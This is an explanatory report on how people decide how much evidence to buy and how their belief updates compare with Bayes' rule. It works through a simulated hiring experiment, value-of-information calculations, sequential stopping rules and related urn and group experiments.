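# How much evidence people gather before judging, and how their belief updates compare with Bayes' rule

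## The evaluator's task and what Bayes' rule requires

Anyone who judges a job candidate, a defendant or a scientific hypothesis starts with some idea of how likely a claim is, gathers evidence, changes their view to some degree, and eventually stops and decides. Economists and psychologists study this process with small artificial tasks in which they set the strength of each piece of evidence, so they can compare what people do with a mathematical standard. The standard for changing beliefs is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence arrives. Evidence gathering is compared with the value of information, by which another piece of evidence is worth gathering if the resulting improvement in the decision is worth more, on average, than the money, time or effort it takes to gather.

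Much of the research on how people evaluate candidates gives every evaluator the same evidence and compares their judgments. Outside the laboratory, evaluators also decide how much evidence to gather. A hiring manager chooses how many references to call, and a doctor chooses how many tests to order. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025) uses a simulated hiring task to study both how people gather evidence and how they respond to it. Evaluators in the task reported a probability at every step.

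### The hiring experiment

In June 2022 the three economists recruited 200 people as candidates through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The candidates took a ten-question multiple-choice test in maths and science. They had 20 seconds per question, to discourage them from looking up answers, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Those who scored in the top half counted as "Above-the-Bar", or qualified, and those in the bottom half counted as unqualified.

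The economists used these candidates to assemble four pools of 25 men and 25 women each. In one pool, 60% of the men and 60% of the women (15 of each) were qualified, and in another, 40% of the men and 40% of the women (10 of each) were. In a third, 60% of the men and 40% of the women were qualified, and in the fourth, 40% of the men and 60% of the women were.

In March 2023, a separate group of 3,200 Prolific participants served as evaluators. The computer randomly assigned each of them to one pool and one of two treatments, with 400 evaluators in each combination. It then drew five candidates from the pool for each evaluator to judge, for a total of 16,000 evaluations. Before the first candidate, evaluators saw pie charts showing what share of the men and what share of the women in their pool were qualified. A table with the same figures stayed at the bottom of every later page. The *prior*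 is the stated share for the candidate's own gender. It gives the probability that the candidate is qualified, before any evidence about that individual.

Each candidate appeared as a short profile listing a gender and four preferences (beach or mountain vacations, lions or tigers, light or dark colors, spring or fall). The preferences were meant to make the candidates look like distinct people, and the economists chose the pools so that the preferences would be almost no help in predicting test scores. In the pool where 40% of each gender was qualified, for instance, 41% of those who preferred the beach were qualified, compared with 39% of those who preferred the mountains.

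The evaluator first used a slider from 0 to 100 percent to report how likely the candidate was to be qualified. This report calls that answer the *initial assessment* to distinguish it from the prior, because the two often differ. Only about 17% of evaluators entered exactly the share they had read in the table, although that was the most common answer.

The evidence consisted of *signals*, each a green plus (positive) or a red minus (negative) that the computer generated at random. A qualified candidate produced a positive signal 75% of the time and a negative one 25% of the time. For an unqualified candidate, the percentages were reversed. A signal was therefore correct with probability 0.75 for either type of candidate, and this probability is its *diagnosticity*. The instructions gave it both as a percentage and as an expected frequency.

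Signals arrived one at a time, and evaluators updated the slider after each. In the *chosen-evidence treatment*, each time they set the slider, they decided whether to give their verdict or pay 5 cents for another signal, up to five. In the *required-evidence treatment*, they had to view all five. In both treatments, the verdict was a yes or no on whether the candidate was qualified, and evaluators moved on to the next candidate without learning whether they had been right.

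People who take online studies for pay have an incentive to skip signals so they can finish sooner. Coffman and colleagues removed that incentive by giving evaluators a filler task of about the same length for each signal they did not buy. In each task, evaluators looked at a random number between 0 and 100, reported whether it was above or below 50, and dragged a slider to it. Someone who bought two signals did three filler tasks. The instructions explained this in advance.

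Every evaluator received $3.50 for taking part. One in ten also earned a bonus on one of their five candidates, picked at random by the computer, so each verdict had a 1-in-50 chance of counting. A correct verdict on that candidate paid $7 and a wrong one 50 cents, less 5 cents for each signal bought in the chosen-evidence treatment. The lottery reduces the reward for accuracy and the price of a signal by the same factor, so it does not change the trade-off between them for someone who cares only about expected earnings. But it makes the stakes small, because the $6.50 gap between a right and a wrong verdict is worth 13 cents per candidate on average.

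Evaluators were paid separately for their slider answers. For each evaluator in the lucky tenth, the computer picked one slider answer and added a dollar if it was within ten percentage points of the true probability. An evaluator who should answer 82% loses nothing by answering 75%, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence about any one person, though an average gap over thousands of answers can still be informative. To compute the true probability, Coffman and colleagues started from the candidates in the pool who matched the profile on every characteristic, not just gender. Five two-way characteristics allow 32 profiles and a pool holds only 50 people, so the starting share for a particular profile could be some way from 40% or 60%, and evaluators could not have worked it out from the charts. This problem does not affect the economists' benchmark for judging signal purchases, which starts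 from the share for gender alone.

The economists fixed most of this in advance. *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Candidate Evaluation* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2023), the study's public registration, listed three main outcomes: the verdict, the last slider answer and the number of signals bought. The registered questions were mainly about gender, such as whether evaluators would need fewer positive signals to pass a man than a woman. The economists found no overall difference in how evaluators treated men and women, but they did find that evaluators who could choose bought too few signals, and that comparisons between the two groups distorted their beliefs.

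### Bayes' rule in odds form

Those beliefs can be called distorted because this task has a correct answer, which is easiest to find with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a probability of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 1.5 give 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

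Write Q for "the candidate is qualified" and + for a positive signal, and read the upright bar as "given". Bayes' rule is then

P(Q | +) = P(+ | Q) × P(Q) / P(+)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability that the candidate is qualified once the signal is in. The same rule holds for the claim that the candidate is not qualified:

P(not Q | +) = P(+ | not Q) × P(not Q) / P(+)

Divide the first line by the second and the term P(+), the overall chance of a positive signal, drops out:

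posterior odds = prior odds × P(+ | Q) / P(+ | not Q)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often a qualified candidate produces the signal with how often an unqualified one does, and it is all the evaluator needs from the signal to update the odds. In the hiring experiment, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3 for a positive signal and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for a negative one. So each positive signal multiplies the odds by 3, and each negative signal divides them by 3.

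If a candidate has a 60% prior probability of being qualified, one positive signal triples the odds from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises the probability to 4.5/5.5, or 82%. A head count gives the same result. Of 100 candidates with this prior, 60 are qualified, and 45 of those produce a positive signal. The other 40 are unqualified, and 10 of those produce one. Qualified candidates therefore account for 45 of the 55 positive signals, or 82%.

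| Signals seen | Odds, 60% prior | Posterior, 60% prior | Odds, 40% prior | Posterior, 40% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |
| One positive | 4.5 | 82% | 2 | 67% |
| One negative | 0.5 | 33% | 0.22 | 18% |
| Two positives | 13.5 | 93% | 6 | 86% |
| One positive, one negative | 1.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Two negatives | 0.17 | 14% | 0.07 | 7% |

In the table, the row for one positive and one negative signal shows the same belief as the row for no signals. These *mixed signals* cancel because one multiplies the odds by 3 and the other divides them by 3. This holds for any starting belief, so someone whose initial assessment was 70% should return to 70%, not to the 60% in the instructions. Mixed signals therefore make it possible to tell a mistake in the starting belief from a mistake in the updating. They were common in the experiment. Among the evaluators who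 had to see all the signals, the first two disagreed for 3,058 of 8,030 candidates (38%), close to the 37.5% that a diagnosticity of 0.75 implies.

For the same reason, the order of the signals does not affect the posterior odds. These equal the prior odds times 3 to the power of the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones. Three positives and two negatives, in any order, therefore give the same posterior odds as a single positive.

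The prior counts for much less than a signal. Membership in a 60% group puts the odds at 1.5, while one signal changes them by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, knowing the candidate's group is worth a little over a third of one signal. A single negative signal lowers a 60% candidate to 33% and reverses the verdict, and a single positive one raises a 40% candidate above 50%. Once an evaluator has seen all five signals, the majority determines the verdict regardless of the candidate's group. Because five is an odd number, one side always leads by at least one signal, which is enough to outweigh the prior.

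Working in odds also helps avoid misreading the sliders, because the same signal moves a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A positive signal adds 22 points at 60% and 27 points at 40%, but only about 6 points at 90%. An evaluator who moves the slider less when already confident may therefore still be following Bayes' rule. A fair test compares each update with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the belief the evaluator held just before the signal.

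### Confirming signals and relative advantage

Some of the findings depend on whether a signal agrees with the evaluator's prior. A *confirming signal* does, so it is a positive signal for a 60% candidate or a negative signal for a 40% candidate. Confirming signals should be slightly more common than disconfirming ones. The chance of a positive signal for a 60% candidate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%, and by symmetry a 40% candidate has the same chance of a negative one. Under Bayes' rule, both kinds of signal change the odds by a factor of 3, but the disconfirming signal changes the probability by more percentage points: a 60% candidate gains 22 points from a positive signal and loses 27 from a negative one. An evaluator can therefore move the slider further after a disconfirming signal without being biased.

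The four pools also allow a comparison by *relative advantage*, which is the prior of the candidate's own group minus the prior of the other group in the pool.

| Pool | Men qualified | Women qualified | Relative advantage of a man | Relative advantage of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-60 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 60-40 | 60% | 40% | +20 | −20 |
| 40-60 | 40% | 60% | −20 | +20 |
| 40-40 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

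A man from the 60-60 pool and a man from the 60-40 pool each have a 60% chance of being qualified, and they produce positive signals at the same rate. The pools differ only in how the women did on the test, which has no bearing on how either man did. The share of qualified women does not appear in the odds formula. Once evaluators know the candidate's own prior, they should give the two men the same initial assessment and, after the same signals, the same posterior.

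Evaluators judged each candidate against the bar, not against the other candidates. The experiment had no fixed number of places, so they could pass all five or none. Loan applications and medical diagnoses work the same way. Hiring is often different when many people apply for one job, because the evaluator has to compare them.

Coffman and colleagues found that evaluators thought more of a man from the 60-40 pool, who has the relative advantage, than of a man from the 60-60 pool. Evaluators might reasonably distrust a figure for 25 men and rely partly on the figure for the whole pool, but this would lead them to think less of the man with the relative advantage, because the whole-pool share is only 50% in the 60-40 pool and 60% in the 60-60 pool.

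### What the benchmark assumes

The Bayesian benchmark is a hypothetical evaluator who starts from the stated share, updates using the odds formula, and buys a signal only when its expected gain exceeds its cost. Real evaluators who do not accept the benchmark's premises can depart from it without being bad at reasoning.

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the diagnosticity. This is a fair assumption in the experiment, since the instructions stated the diagnosticity twice. A manager who phones a former employer has no such number, and two managers who draw different conclusions from the same lukewarm reference may disagree about how reliable former employers are.

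The signals must also be independent, meaning that once the truth about the candidate is fixed, one signal doesn't help predict the next. A computer that makes a fresh random draw each time meets this condition, but references often don't. If the second referee relies mostly on the first one's opinion, the second good report should multiply the odds by much less than 3. If it only repeats that opinion, it should multiply them by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

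The comparison with Bayes' rule assumes that evaluators believed the signals worked as described, but people in online studies sometimes suspect a trick. Suppose an evaluator privately thinks that a signal is right 65% of the time and not 75%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 0.65/0.35, about 1.9, and a positive signal takes a 60% candidate to 74% instead of 82%. This evaluator appears to *under-infer*, or treat the signal as weaker evidence than it is, even though they applied Bayes' rule correctly to what they believe. Researchers cannot tell from the slider responses alone whether an evaluator distrusts the signals or trusts them but updates too little. Mistrust explains other departures from Bayes' rule less well. If the evaluator discounts good and bad signals equally, one of each should still cancel, and neither the order of the signals nor the other group's test results should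 matter.

### Did the evaluators understand the task?

These comparisons are informative only if evaluators understood the instructions and did not click at random. Coffman and colleagues included seven comprehension questions in the instructions, on points such as what Above-the-Bar means and how the bonus works, and participants had to answer them correctly before moving on to the candidates. About a quarter of participants also chose to watch a demonstration video. The median evaluator spent just under 18 minutes on the study, and more than 90% spent at least ten. The main results hold when the economists drop the fastest and slowest 5%.

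The behavior itself is more reassuring. Evaluators saw a signal and reset the slider over 58,000 times, and in 92% of those cases they moved it in the right direction, up after a plus and down after a minus. More than half of the evaluators got the direction right every time, and 90% of all evaluators got it right at least three-quarters of the time. Their verdicts were consistent with their final slider positions in 97% of cases, with the slider at 50% or above for candidates they called qualified and at 50% or below for those they called unqualified. About 80% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 60% for someone who ignored the signals and used only the group share.

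These tests measure direction and consistency, and a person can pass them with poor beliefs. An evaluator who moved the slider just one point in the right direction after every signal would score 100% on the first, and one who stuck to a badly mistaken initial assessment would score 100% on the second. The checks do rule out confusion about which way the evidence pointed, so when evaluators stop short of 82% or overshoot it, the more likely explanation is how much weight they gave the signal.

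## How many signals are worth buying

Information is worth paying for when it might change what someone decides. In the hiring experiment, an evaluator who buys no signals about a candidate with a 60% prior should call the candidate qualified, and will be right 60% of the time. An evaluator who buys one signal and follows it will be right 75% of the time, because each signal is 75% accurate. If this verdict is the one that counts for the bonus, a correct answer pays $6.50 more than a wrong one, so the extra 15 percentage points are worth 97.5 cents, while the signal costs 5 cents.

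The 97.5 cents is the signal's *value of information*: what the evaluator can expect to earn by deciding after seeing it, minus what they can expect to earn by deciding now, before subtracting the price. In this task,

value = $6.50 × (chance of a correct verdict with the signal − chance without it)

If the evaluator would give the same verdict whatever the signal showed, the two chances are equal and the signal on its own is worth nothing, even though it would change the evaluator's belief. It may still be worth buying if it could move that belief far enough for a later signal to reverse the verdict.

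### Working backward from the fifth signal

The value of the first signal depends on what the evaluator would do after seeing it, including whether they would buy more. Backward induction therefore starts by finding the best choice when only one signal is left, uses that answer to find the best choice when two are left, and continues back to the first. The figures below are new calculations from the experiment's payments, prices and signal strength. They agree with Coffman and colleagues' report that an evaluator following their Bayesian benchmark always buys at least three signals.

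Suppose the evaluator has seen four signals about a 60% candidate. If they split two and two, the probability is back at 60%, and a fifth signal is worth 97.5 cents. If they split three to one, a fifth signal would make the split four to one or three to two. Neither would change the verdict, so the evaluator should stop.

After three signals, the evaluator should stop if all three agree, because two more cannot overturn them. If the candidate has two positives and one negative, the probability is 82%. Two more negatives, which have a 15% chance of occurring, would lower it to 33%. Switching the verdict then would raise the chance of being right from 33% to 67%, so the option to switch is worth 0.153 × 0.333 × $6.50, or 33 cents. The expected cost of the extra signals is only 6.7 cents, because the evaluator buys the fifth only if the fourth is negative.

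The closest call comes after two positive signals. The probability is already 93%, and only three negatives in a row would reverse the verdict. A qualified candidate produces three negatives with probability 1/64 and an unqualified one with probability 27/64, so the overall chance is

0.931 × 1/64 + 0.069 × 27/64 = 4.4%

Those three negatives would again leave the probability at 33%, and switching would again raise the chance of being right by 33 percentage points. That makes the option worth 0.0436 × 0.333 × $6.50, or about 9.5 cents. To keep it open, the evaluator pays for a third signal, for a fourth if the third is negative (a 28% chance), and for a fifth if the fourth is negative too (10%). That averages 1.38 signals, or about 6.9 cents. The Bayesian therefore buys the third signal, by a margin of under 3 cents.

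The table lists every situation the Bayesian can reach with a 60% candidate. The gain is the evaluator's expected benefit from following the best plan from that point instead of deciding at once. Swapping the positives and negatives and subtracting each probability from 100% gives the table for a 40% candidate.

| Signals seen | Probability qualified | Gain from going on | Expected cost | Best choice |
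|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 192.7¢ | 18.9¢ | Buy |
| 1 positive | 82% | 60.2¢ | 13.6¢ | Buy |
| 1 negative | 33% | 138.0¢ | 14.2¢ | Buy |
| 2 positive | 93% | 9.5¢ | 6.9¢ | Buy |
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 60% | 158.4¢ | 11.9¢ | Buy |
| 2 negative | 14% | 30.5¢ | 7.3¢ | Buy |
| 3 positive | 98% | 0 | – | Stop |
| 2 positive, 1 negative | 82% | 33.2¢ | 6.7¢ | Buy |
| 1 positive, 2 negative | 33% | 94.8¢ | 7.1¢ | Buy |
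| 3 negative | 5% | 0 | – | Stop |
| 3 positive, 1 negative | 93% | 0 | – | Stop |
| 2 positive, 2 negative | 60% | 97.5¢ | 5.0¢ | Buy |
| 1 positive, 3 negative | 14% | 0 | – | Stop |

The stopping rule works like a best-of-five match. The evaluator buys signals until three agree, because the remaining signals could not then reverse the majority. This takes three signals in about 44% of cases, four in 35% and five in 21%, for an average of 3.8. The verdict is always the one that all five signals would have given, and it is correct 89.6% of the time.

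An evaluator who decides without buying any signals loses about $1.74, net of what the signals would have cost, if that verdict is the one paid. Stopping after two positive signals for a 60% candidate loses less than 3 cents, and it would be the right choice if signals cost 7 cents each.

That decision also depends on the evaluator's starting belief. Someone who started at 70% for the same candidate would be at 95% after two positives, and three negatives after that would bring them down only to 44%. Switching would then help so little that the option is worth under 3 cents, so this evaluator should stop at two. An evaluator whose starting belief is too strong can therefore buy fewer than three signals and still be choosing sensibly given that belief.

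### The error of looking one step ahead

An evaluator who considers only whether the next signal is worth its price can stop too early. After one positive signal for a 60% candidate, the probability that the candidate is qualified is 82%. Another positive would raise it to 93% and a negative would lower it to 60%. The verdict is "qualified" in both cases, so the next signal seems worthless and the evaluator stops. But two negatives would lower the probability to 33% and reverse the verdict. The chance to buy two more signals is worth 33 cents, and the chance to buy up to four is worth 60 cents, against an expected cost of less than 14 cents.

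An evaluator who used this shortcut throughout would buy 1.8 signals on average and be right 82.8% of the time. That is much better than buying nothing, but it earns about 34 cents less than the full solution.

In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) call this kind of reasoning myopic because it assumes that only one more observation will follow, even when many are available. They explain that decision analysts and designers of expert systems (programs that give specialist advice) relied on it because the exact calculation has to cover every possible sequence of observations, and there are quickly too many to compute. The hiring task is small enough to solve exactly by hand.

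The shortcut fails because signals do not always have diminishing returns. If the evaluator of a 60% candidate had to fix the number of signals in advance, one signal would give a correct verdict 75% of the time, two 78.8%, three 84.4%, four 86.5% and five 89.6%. The third signal adds more than the second, and the fifth adds more than the fourth, because an even number of signals can end in a tie. The evaluator then has only the prior to go on, and one more signal breaks the tie.

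Returns can even start at zero, because a small enough amount of information cannot change someone's choice unless they are exactly undecided. Economists call this the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity, after a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, give an example from their experiment. Participants guess whether a jar is red or blue, and each signal is a ball that matches the jar's color 60% of the time. Someone who has already seen three red balls and one blue gains nothing by buying one or two more, because even two blue balls would only produce a tie. Three could change the guess, so this person should buy either none or at least three.

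The same example shows how much a signal's value depends on what comes after it. If the participant knows that more balls will arrive free later, even one purchased ball could be decisive. Aycinena and colleagues conclude that a promise of free information can lead people who already lean one way to buy more.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) describes a computer program that makes this mistake. The program must choose between an item known to be worth 1 and an item of uncertain value, expected to be worth 0. It can measure the uncertain item, but each measurement is very noisy and has a small fixed cost. Because the program considers only one measurement at a time, it takes none and picks the known item, even though several in a row would be worth their cost. In this example, the value added by each measurement rises up to the third and then falls.

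Lumpy returns also affect how to divide a budget. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* examines how to pick the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally. A manager with time for ten reference calls and ten similar applicants for one job might do better to make several calls about a few applicants than one call about each.

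How general the pattern is depends partly on how one measures the amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proposes a measure that lets information take whatever form is most useful for the decision. Under this measure, returns do diminish, and even the first small amount of information is valuable. The evaluators in the hiring experiment could buy only whole signals of one fixed strength, so their returns were still uneven.

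### When evidence has no limit

Because the Bayesian can buy at most five signals, the best rule depends on how many are left as well as on the current probability. After two positives, the probability is 93% and the Bayesian buys another signal. After three positives and a negative, the probability is again 93%, but the Bayesian stops because the one remaining signal could not reverse the verdict.

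Without a limit on the number of signals, the best choice depends only on the current belief. Statisticians worked this out during the Second World War. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, received a question about testing, and Abraham Wald answered it by inventing sequential analysis, in which the results so far determine whether to collect more data. Wald (1945) set out the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The government restricted it under the Espionage Act because it was useful for developing military equipment, according to a passage from Wald's later book that Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022) quote in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*.

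Wald's test keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. Given a prior, this is the same as stopping when the probability of the claim rises above one fixed threshold or falls below another. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) uses backward induction to solve the general problem, in which a decision maker can either act or pay to sample again at each stage.

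The thresholds stay constant because an evaluator at 93% faces the same prices, stakes and endless supply of signals whether they got there with two signals or twenty, and the money already spent can't be recovered. More evidence is worth its price between the thresholds, but not near 0% or 100%, where it is unlikely to change the decision.

If the hiring task had no limit on signals and nothing else changed, the best rule for a candidate with a 60% prior chance of being qualified would be to continue until positives led by three or negatives led by four. A lead of three positives raises the probability that the candidate is qualified to 97.6%. Because the prior favors the candidate, a lead of three negatives makes the evaluator only 94.7% sure that the candidate is unqualified, and a fourth raises this to 98.2%. A single confidence threshold between 94.7% and 97.6% would therefore produce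 both stopping points. The evaluator would buy 6.5 signals on average and be right 97.8% of the time. After two positives, continuing would be worth about 18 cents more than it cost, so whether to buy a third signal would no longer be a close call.

The thresholds depend on the price of evidence and the cost of each kind of mistake. In a worked example from QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, either mistake costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25. The decision maker stops when the probability of the claim falls to about 26% or rises to about 79%. Doubling the price of an observation cuts the average number of observations from 3.3 to 1.5. If wrongly accepting the claim costs 50 instead of 25, the upper threshold rises to 90% and the lower one to 30%. A juror who thinks it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one should therefore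 demand more evidence to convict and accept less to acquit. In the hiring experiment both mistakes cost the same, so there is no such asymmetry.

### Why deciding along the way is better than fixing the number in advance

Evaluators often decide how much evidence to gather before seeing any, for example by asking every applicant for three references. This wastes effort on clear cases and can leave too little evidence for doubtful ones. In the hiring task, an evaluator who commits to five signals is right exactly as often as the Bayesian, but pays 25 cents instead of an average of 19.

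In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that Wald's test for choosing between two hypotheses needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, among all tests that make each type of error no more often than it does.

When evidence is plentiful, buying labels one at a time can lead to far fewer errors than buying a fixed number. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely possibilities and labels that are right 75% of the time, the same accuracy as the signals in the hiring experiment. Someone who buys twenty labels and follows the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. Someone who buys one at a time and stops when one side leads by about ten also uses twenty on average, but is wrong only 0.0017% of the time.

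The second figure follows from the odds formula. A lead of ten labels multiplies the odds by 3 to the tenth power, so they are 59,049 to 1 when the buyer stops. Reaching that lead takes about twenty labels because, on average, three out of four add one to the correct answer's lead and the fourth subtracts one, for a gain of half a label each. The buyer with a fixed twenty sometimes ends up with ten labels on each side and has to guess. The sequential buyer never stops at a tie, and the labels saved in easy cases offset the extra ones bought in hard cases.

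Being able to stop at any moment helps less when evidence is expensive relative to the stakes. In Reshidi and colleagues' task, a correct guess between two possibilities earns $2, and watching evidence accumulate on a screen costs 40 cents a minute. Someone who must choose the viewing time in advance should pick about 30 seconds, and will be right 72% of the time. Someone who can stop at any moment should wait until one possibility is 81% likely, which takes 39 seconds on average. After paying for the viewing time, the first person earns about $1.25 a round and the second about $1.36. The second person watches longer on average because each second is more useful when they can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

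### Risk aversion and the cost of thinking

The benchmark assumes that evaluators care only about average earnings. Risk aversion would affect it in two opposing ways. A signal makes the bad outcome less likely, which a cautious person values, but they also pay for it when their verdict is wrong and they have the least money. Coffman and colleagues judge that typical levels of risk aversion would not meaningfully change their conclusions. Aycinena and colleagues likewise find that willingness to pay for signals in their jar task can rise or fall as risk aversion increases, and that the effect is tiny at plausible levels.

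The closest call in the hiring task is whether to buy a third signal after two positives. An evaluator with logarithmic utility, a standard form of moderate risk aversion in which doubling one's money is worth the same at any level, should still buy it, even if they treat the bonus as all the money they have. Under the same assumption, someone twice as risk-averse (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2) should skip it, but they should buy it if they also count the $3.50 they receive for taking part.

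Mental effort makes much more difference. The filler tasks evened out the time, but interpreting a signal may still be more tiring than dragging a slider to a given number. Evaluators make that effort for every signal they buy, while the price and the reward apply to only one verdict in fifty. The first signal, worth 97.5 cents if the verdict counts, is worth just under 2 cents on average, and its price averages a tenth of a cent. If the extra effort of handling a signal feels as bad as losing 1.9 cents, the best plan is to buy none. At the study's base pay, evaluators earned that much in about six seconds. After two positives, the threshold for stopping is less than a twentieth of a cent per signal.

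Coffman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this cost precisely, so they cannot fully rule out that evaluators who bought few signals were choosing what was best for them.

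## How much evidence people gather when they can choose

In the hiring experiment, an evaluator who follows the Bayesian benchmark never buys fewer than three signals about a candidate, and buys 3.8 on average. Real evaluators in the chosen-evidence treatment bought 2.3 on average, with a median of two. In a quarter of cases they bought none and judged the candidate on the profile alone. Coffman and colleagues found that evaluators bought fewer than three signals in 54% of cases.

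The economists report how many evaluations reached each signal, and the full distribution follows from those counts.

| Signals bought | Evaluators (rounded) | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 17% | 44% |
| 4 | 9% | 35% |
| 5 | 20% | 21% |

Evaluators most often bought no signals, and their second most common choice was to buy all five. They stopped at three or four in only 26% of cases, compared with 79% for the Bayesian.

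Most evaluators who bought no signals about one candidate did buy them about another. About 11% of evaluators never bought a signal about any of their five candidates, and they account for 43% of the cases with no signals. The other 57% came from evaluators who bought signals about some candidates but not others. The pool made no significant difference to how many signals evaluators bought.

### What the missing signals were worth

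The 54% figure includes both trivial and expensive shortfalls. If the verdict on a 60% candidate is the one that counts for the bonus, stopping after two positive signals lowers the evaluator's expected earnings by less than 3 cents, according to the calculations in the previous section. Stopping after a single positive signal lowers them by 47 cents, stopping after one positive and one negative by $1.47, and buying no signals by $1.74.

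Trivial shortfalls can't make up most of the total. Evaluators stopped at two signals in only 18% of cases, while in 37% they bought one or none. Many of those who bought two also stopped at a bad time. Of the evaluators who had seen two signals, 28% stopped there, and a confirming second signal made stopping only about 8 percentage points more likely than a disconfirming one. So roughly two in five of those who stopped at two had just seen a signal that went against the prior. Their two signals were either mixed, and so cancelled out, or both contradicted the prior.

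Coffman and colleagues also calculated what another signal would have been worth when each evaluator stopped, based on the probability the evaluator had just reported. It was worth more than 50 cents in about half of cases and more than $1 in a third. Because the calculation relies on evaluators' own beliefs, it does not treat stopping as a mistake when they were already sure, even if they were wrong to be sure. The evaluators who passed up more than $1 had reported probabilities that showed they were still unsure.

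Since only one verdict in fifty counted, the mental effort of handling another signal could still outweigh these sums. But evaluators who could choose how many signals to buy took about three minutes longer than those who had to view all five, apparently because the filler tasks were slower than the signals they replaced. They also earned less. Based on how often each group was right, an evaluator who had to view all five signals would earn roughly 40 cents more on a verdict that counted, even after paying for them.

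Some evaluators made the opposite mistake and bought signals that could not help them. After four signals, a fifth can change a Bayesian's verdict only if the first four split two and two. Whatever the first three signals showed, the chance of that split is at most 42%. Yet evaluators who had seen four signals bought the fifth 68% of the time, so in at least a quarter of these cases they paid for a signal that should not have mattered. Each signal cost only 5 cents, so this mistake was much cheaper than buying nothing.

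### Stopping early with the right probability on the screen

Evaluators might buy too little evidence because they misread it and feel surer than they should. If that were the whole explanation, people would gather the right amount once the updating was done for them. Reshidi and colleagues tested this in the viewing task from the previous section, in which people pay by the minute to watch evidence accumulate before they guess. A scale on the screen showed the correct probability of each possibility and updated five times a second, so participants only had to decide when they were sure enough, without applying Bayes' rule themselves.

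The researchers ran the experiment with 254 people in a laboratory at Princeton University. Each person took part in one of six versions and played 30 rounds that could count for pay. In one version, 34 people decided alone and could stop whenever they liked. The best plan was to wait until one possibility was 81% likely. On average, they stopped at 77%, after 34 seconds, compared with 39 seconds under the best plan. The shortfall was much smaller than the one in the hiring experiment, and it cost them only about 6 cents a round out of a possible $1.36.

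Participants also settled for less certainty the longer they waited. The best threshold stays at 81% throughout, but Reshidi and colleagues estimate that each extra minute of waiting raised the chance of stopping as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of certainty would have, so someone ready to stop at 80% at the start of a round would be equally ready at about 76% a minute later. In one round, several people let the probability reach nearly 80% without stopping, then stopped later when it had fallen back close to 50%. As a result, the decisions that took longest tended to be made with the least certainty, even though everyone could see the probability on the screen. Brown and colleagues (2011), whose work Reshidi and colleagues discuss, found that the lowest wage people would accept in a simulated job search also fell as they kept looking, although the offers got no worse.

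*Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) reports results for people who could stop at any moment. Their 2022 working paper also covers people who had to fix their viewing time before seeing any evidence. The 31 who did this alone chose 42 seconds on average, when 30 would have been best. They watched for too long even though they faced the same price and prize as the people who stopped too early. A general reluctance to pay for evidence therefore can't explain why people stop early when they decide as they go.

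In the other four versions, people worked in groups of three whose members saw the same evidence and received the same payoff. In theory, the voting rule should make no difference, and every group that could stop at any moment should wait for 81%. Groups that needed all three members to agree stopped at 82% on average, after 47 seconds. Groups that needed only two to agree stopped at 73%, after 23 seconds.

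Some of this gap would appear even if nobody changed their behavior, because a unanimous decision has to wait for the member who wants the most evidence. To separate this effect from changes in behavior, Reshidi and colleagues combined people from the individual version into imaginary groups of three and worked out when each group would have stopped. The real unanimous groups stopped at about the same point as the imaginary ones, but the real majority groups stopped sooner, so people became hastier when two others could decide without them. A hiring panel that decides by majority might stop gathering evidence early for the same reason.

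### Cheap evidence and expensive evidence

In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) varied the price of evidence and kept the rest of the task the same. They told 162 students at an Australian university that a computer had picked one of two urns at random. One urn held six white balls and four black ones, and the other held four white and six black. Every two seconds the computer drew a ball, showed it to the student and put it back, until the student stopped the draws and guessed which urn it was using. Psychologists have long used similar bead-drawing tasks to study how quickly people reach conclusions.

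A correct guess paid 20 Australian dollars and a wrong one paid nothing. Each student played 80 rounds, one of which counted for pay, and had a $10 allowance in each round for buying balls. A ball cost 10 cents, 50 cents or a dollar, depending on the student.

A ball matches the urn's main color only 60% of the time, so each ball drawn multiplies the odds by 1.5, compared with 3 for a signal in the hiring experiment. When a ball costs 10 cents, the best plan is to keep buying balls until one color leads by five. At 50 cents a lead of two is enough, and at a dollar the student should buy one ball and guess its color. Descamps and colleagues compared these plans with what the students did.

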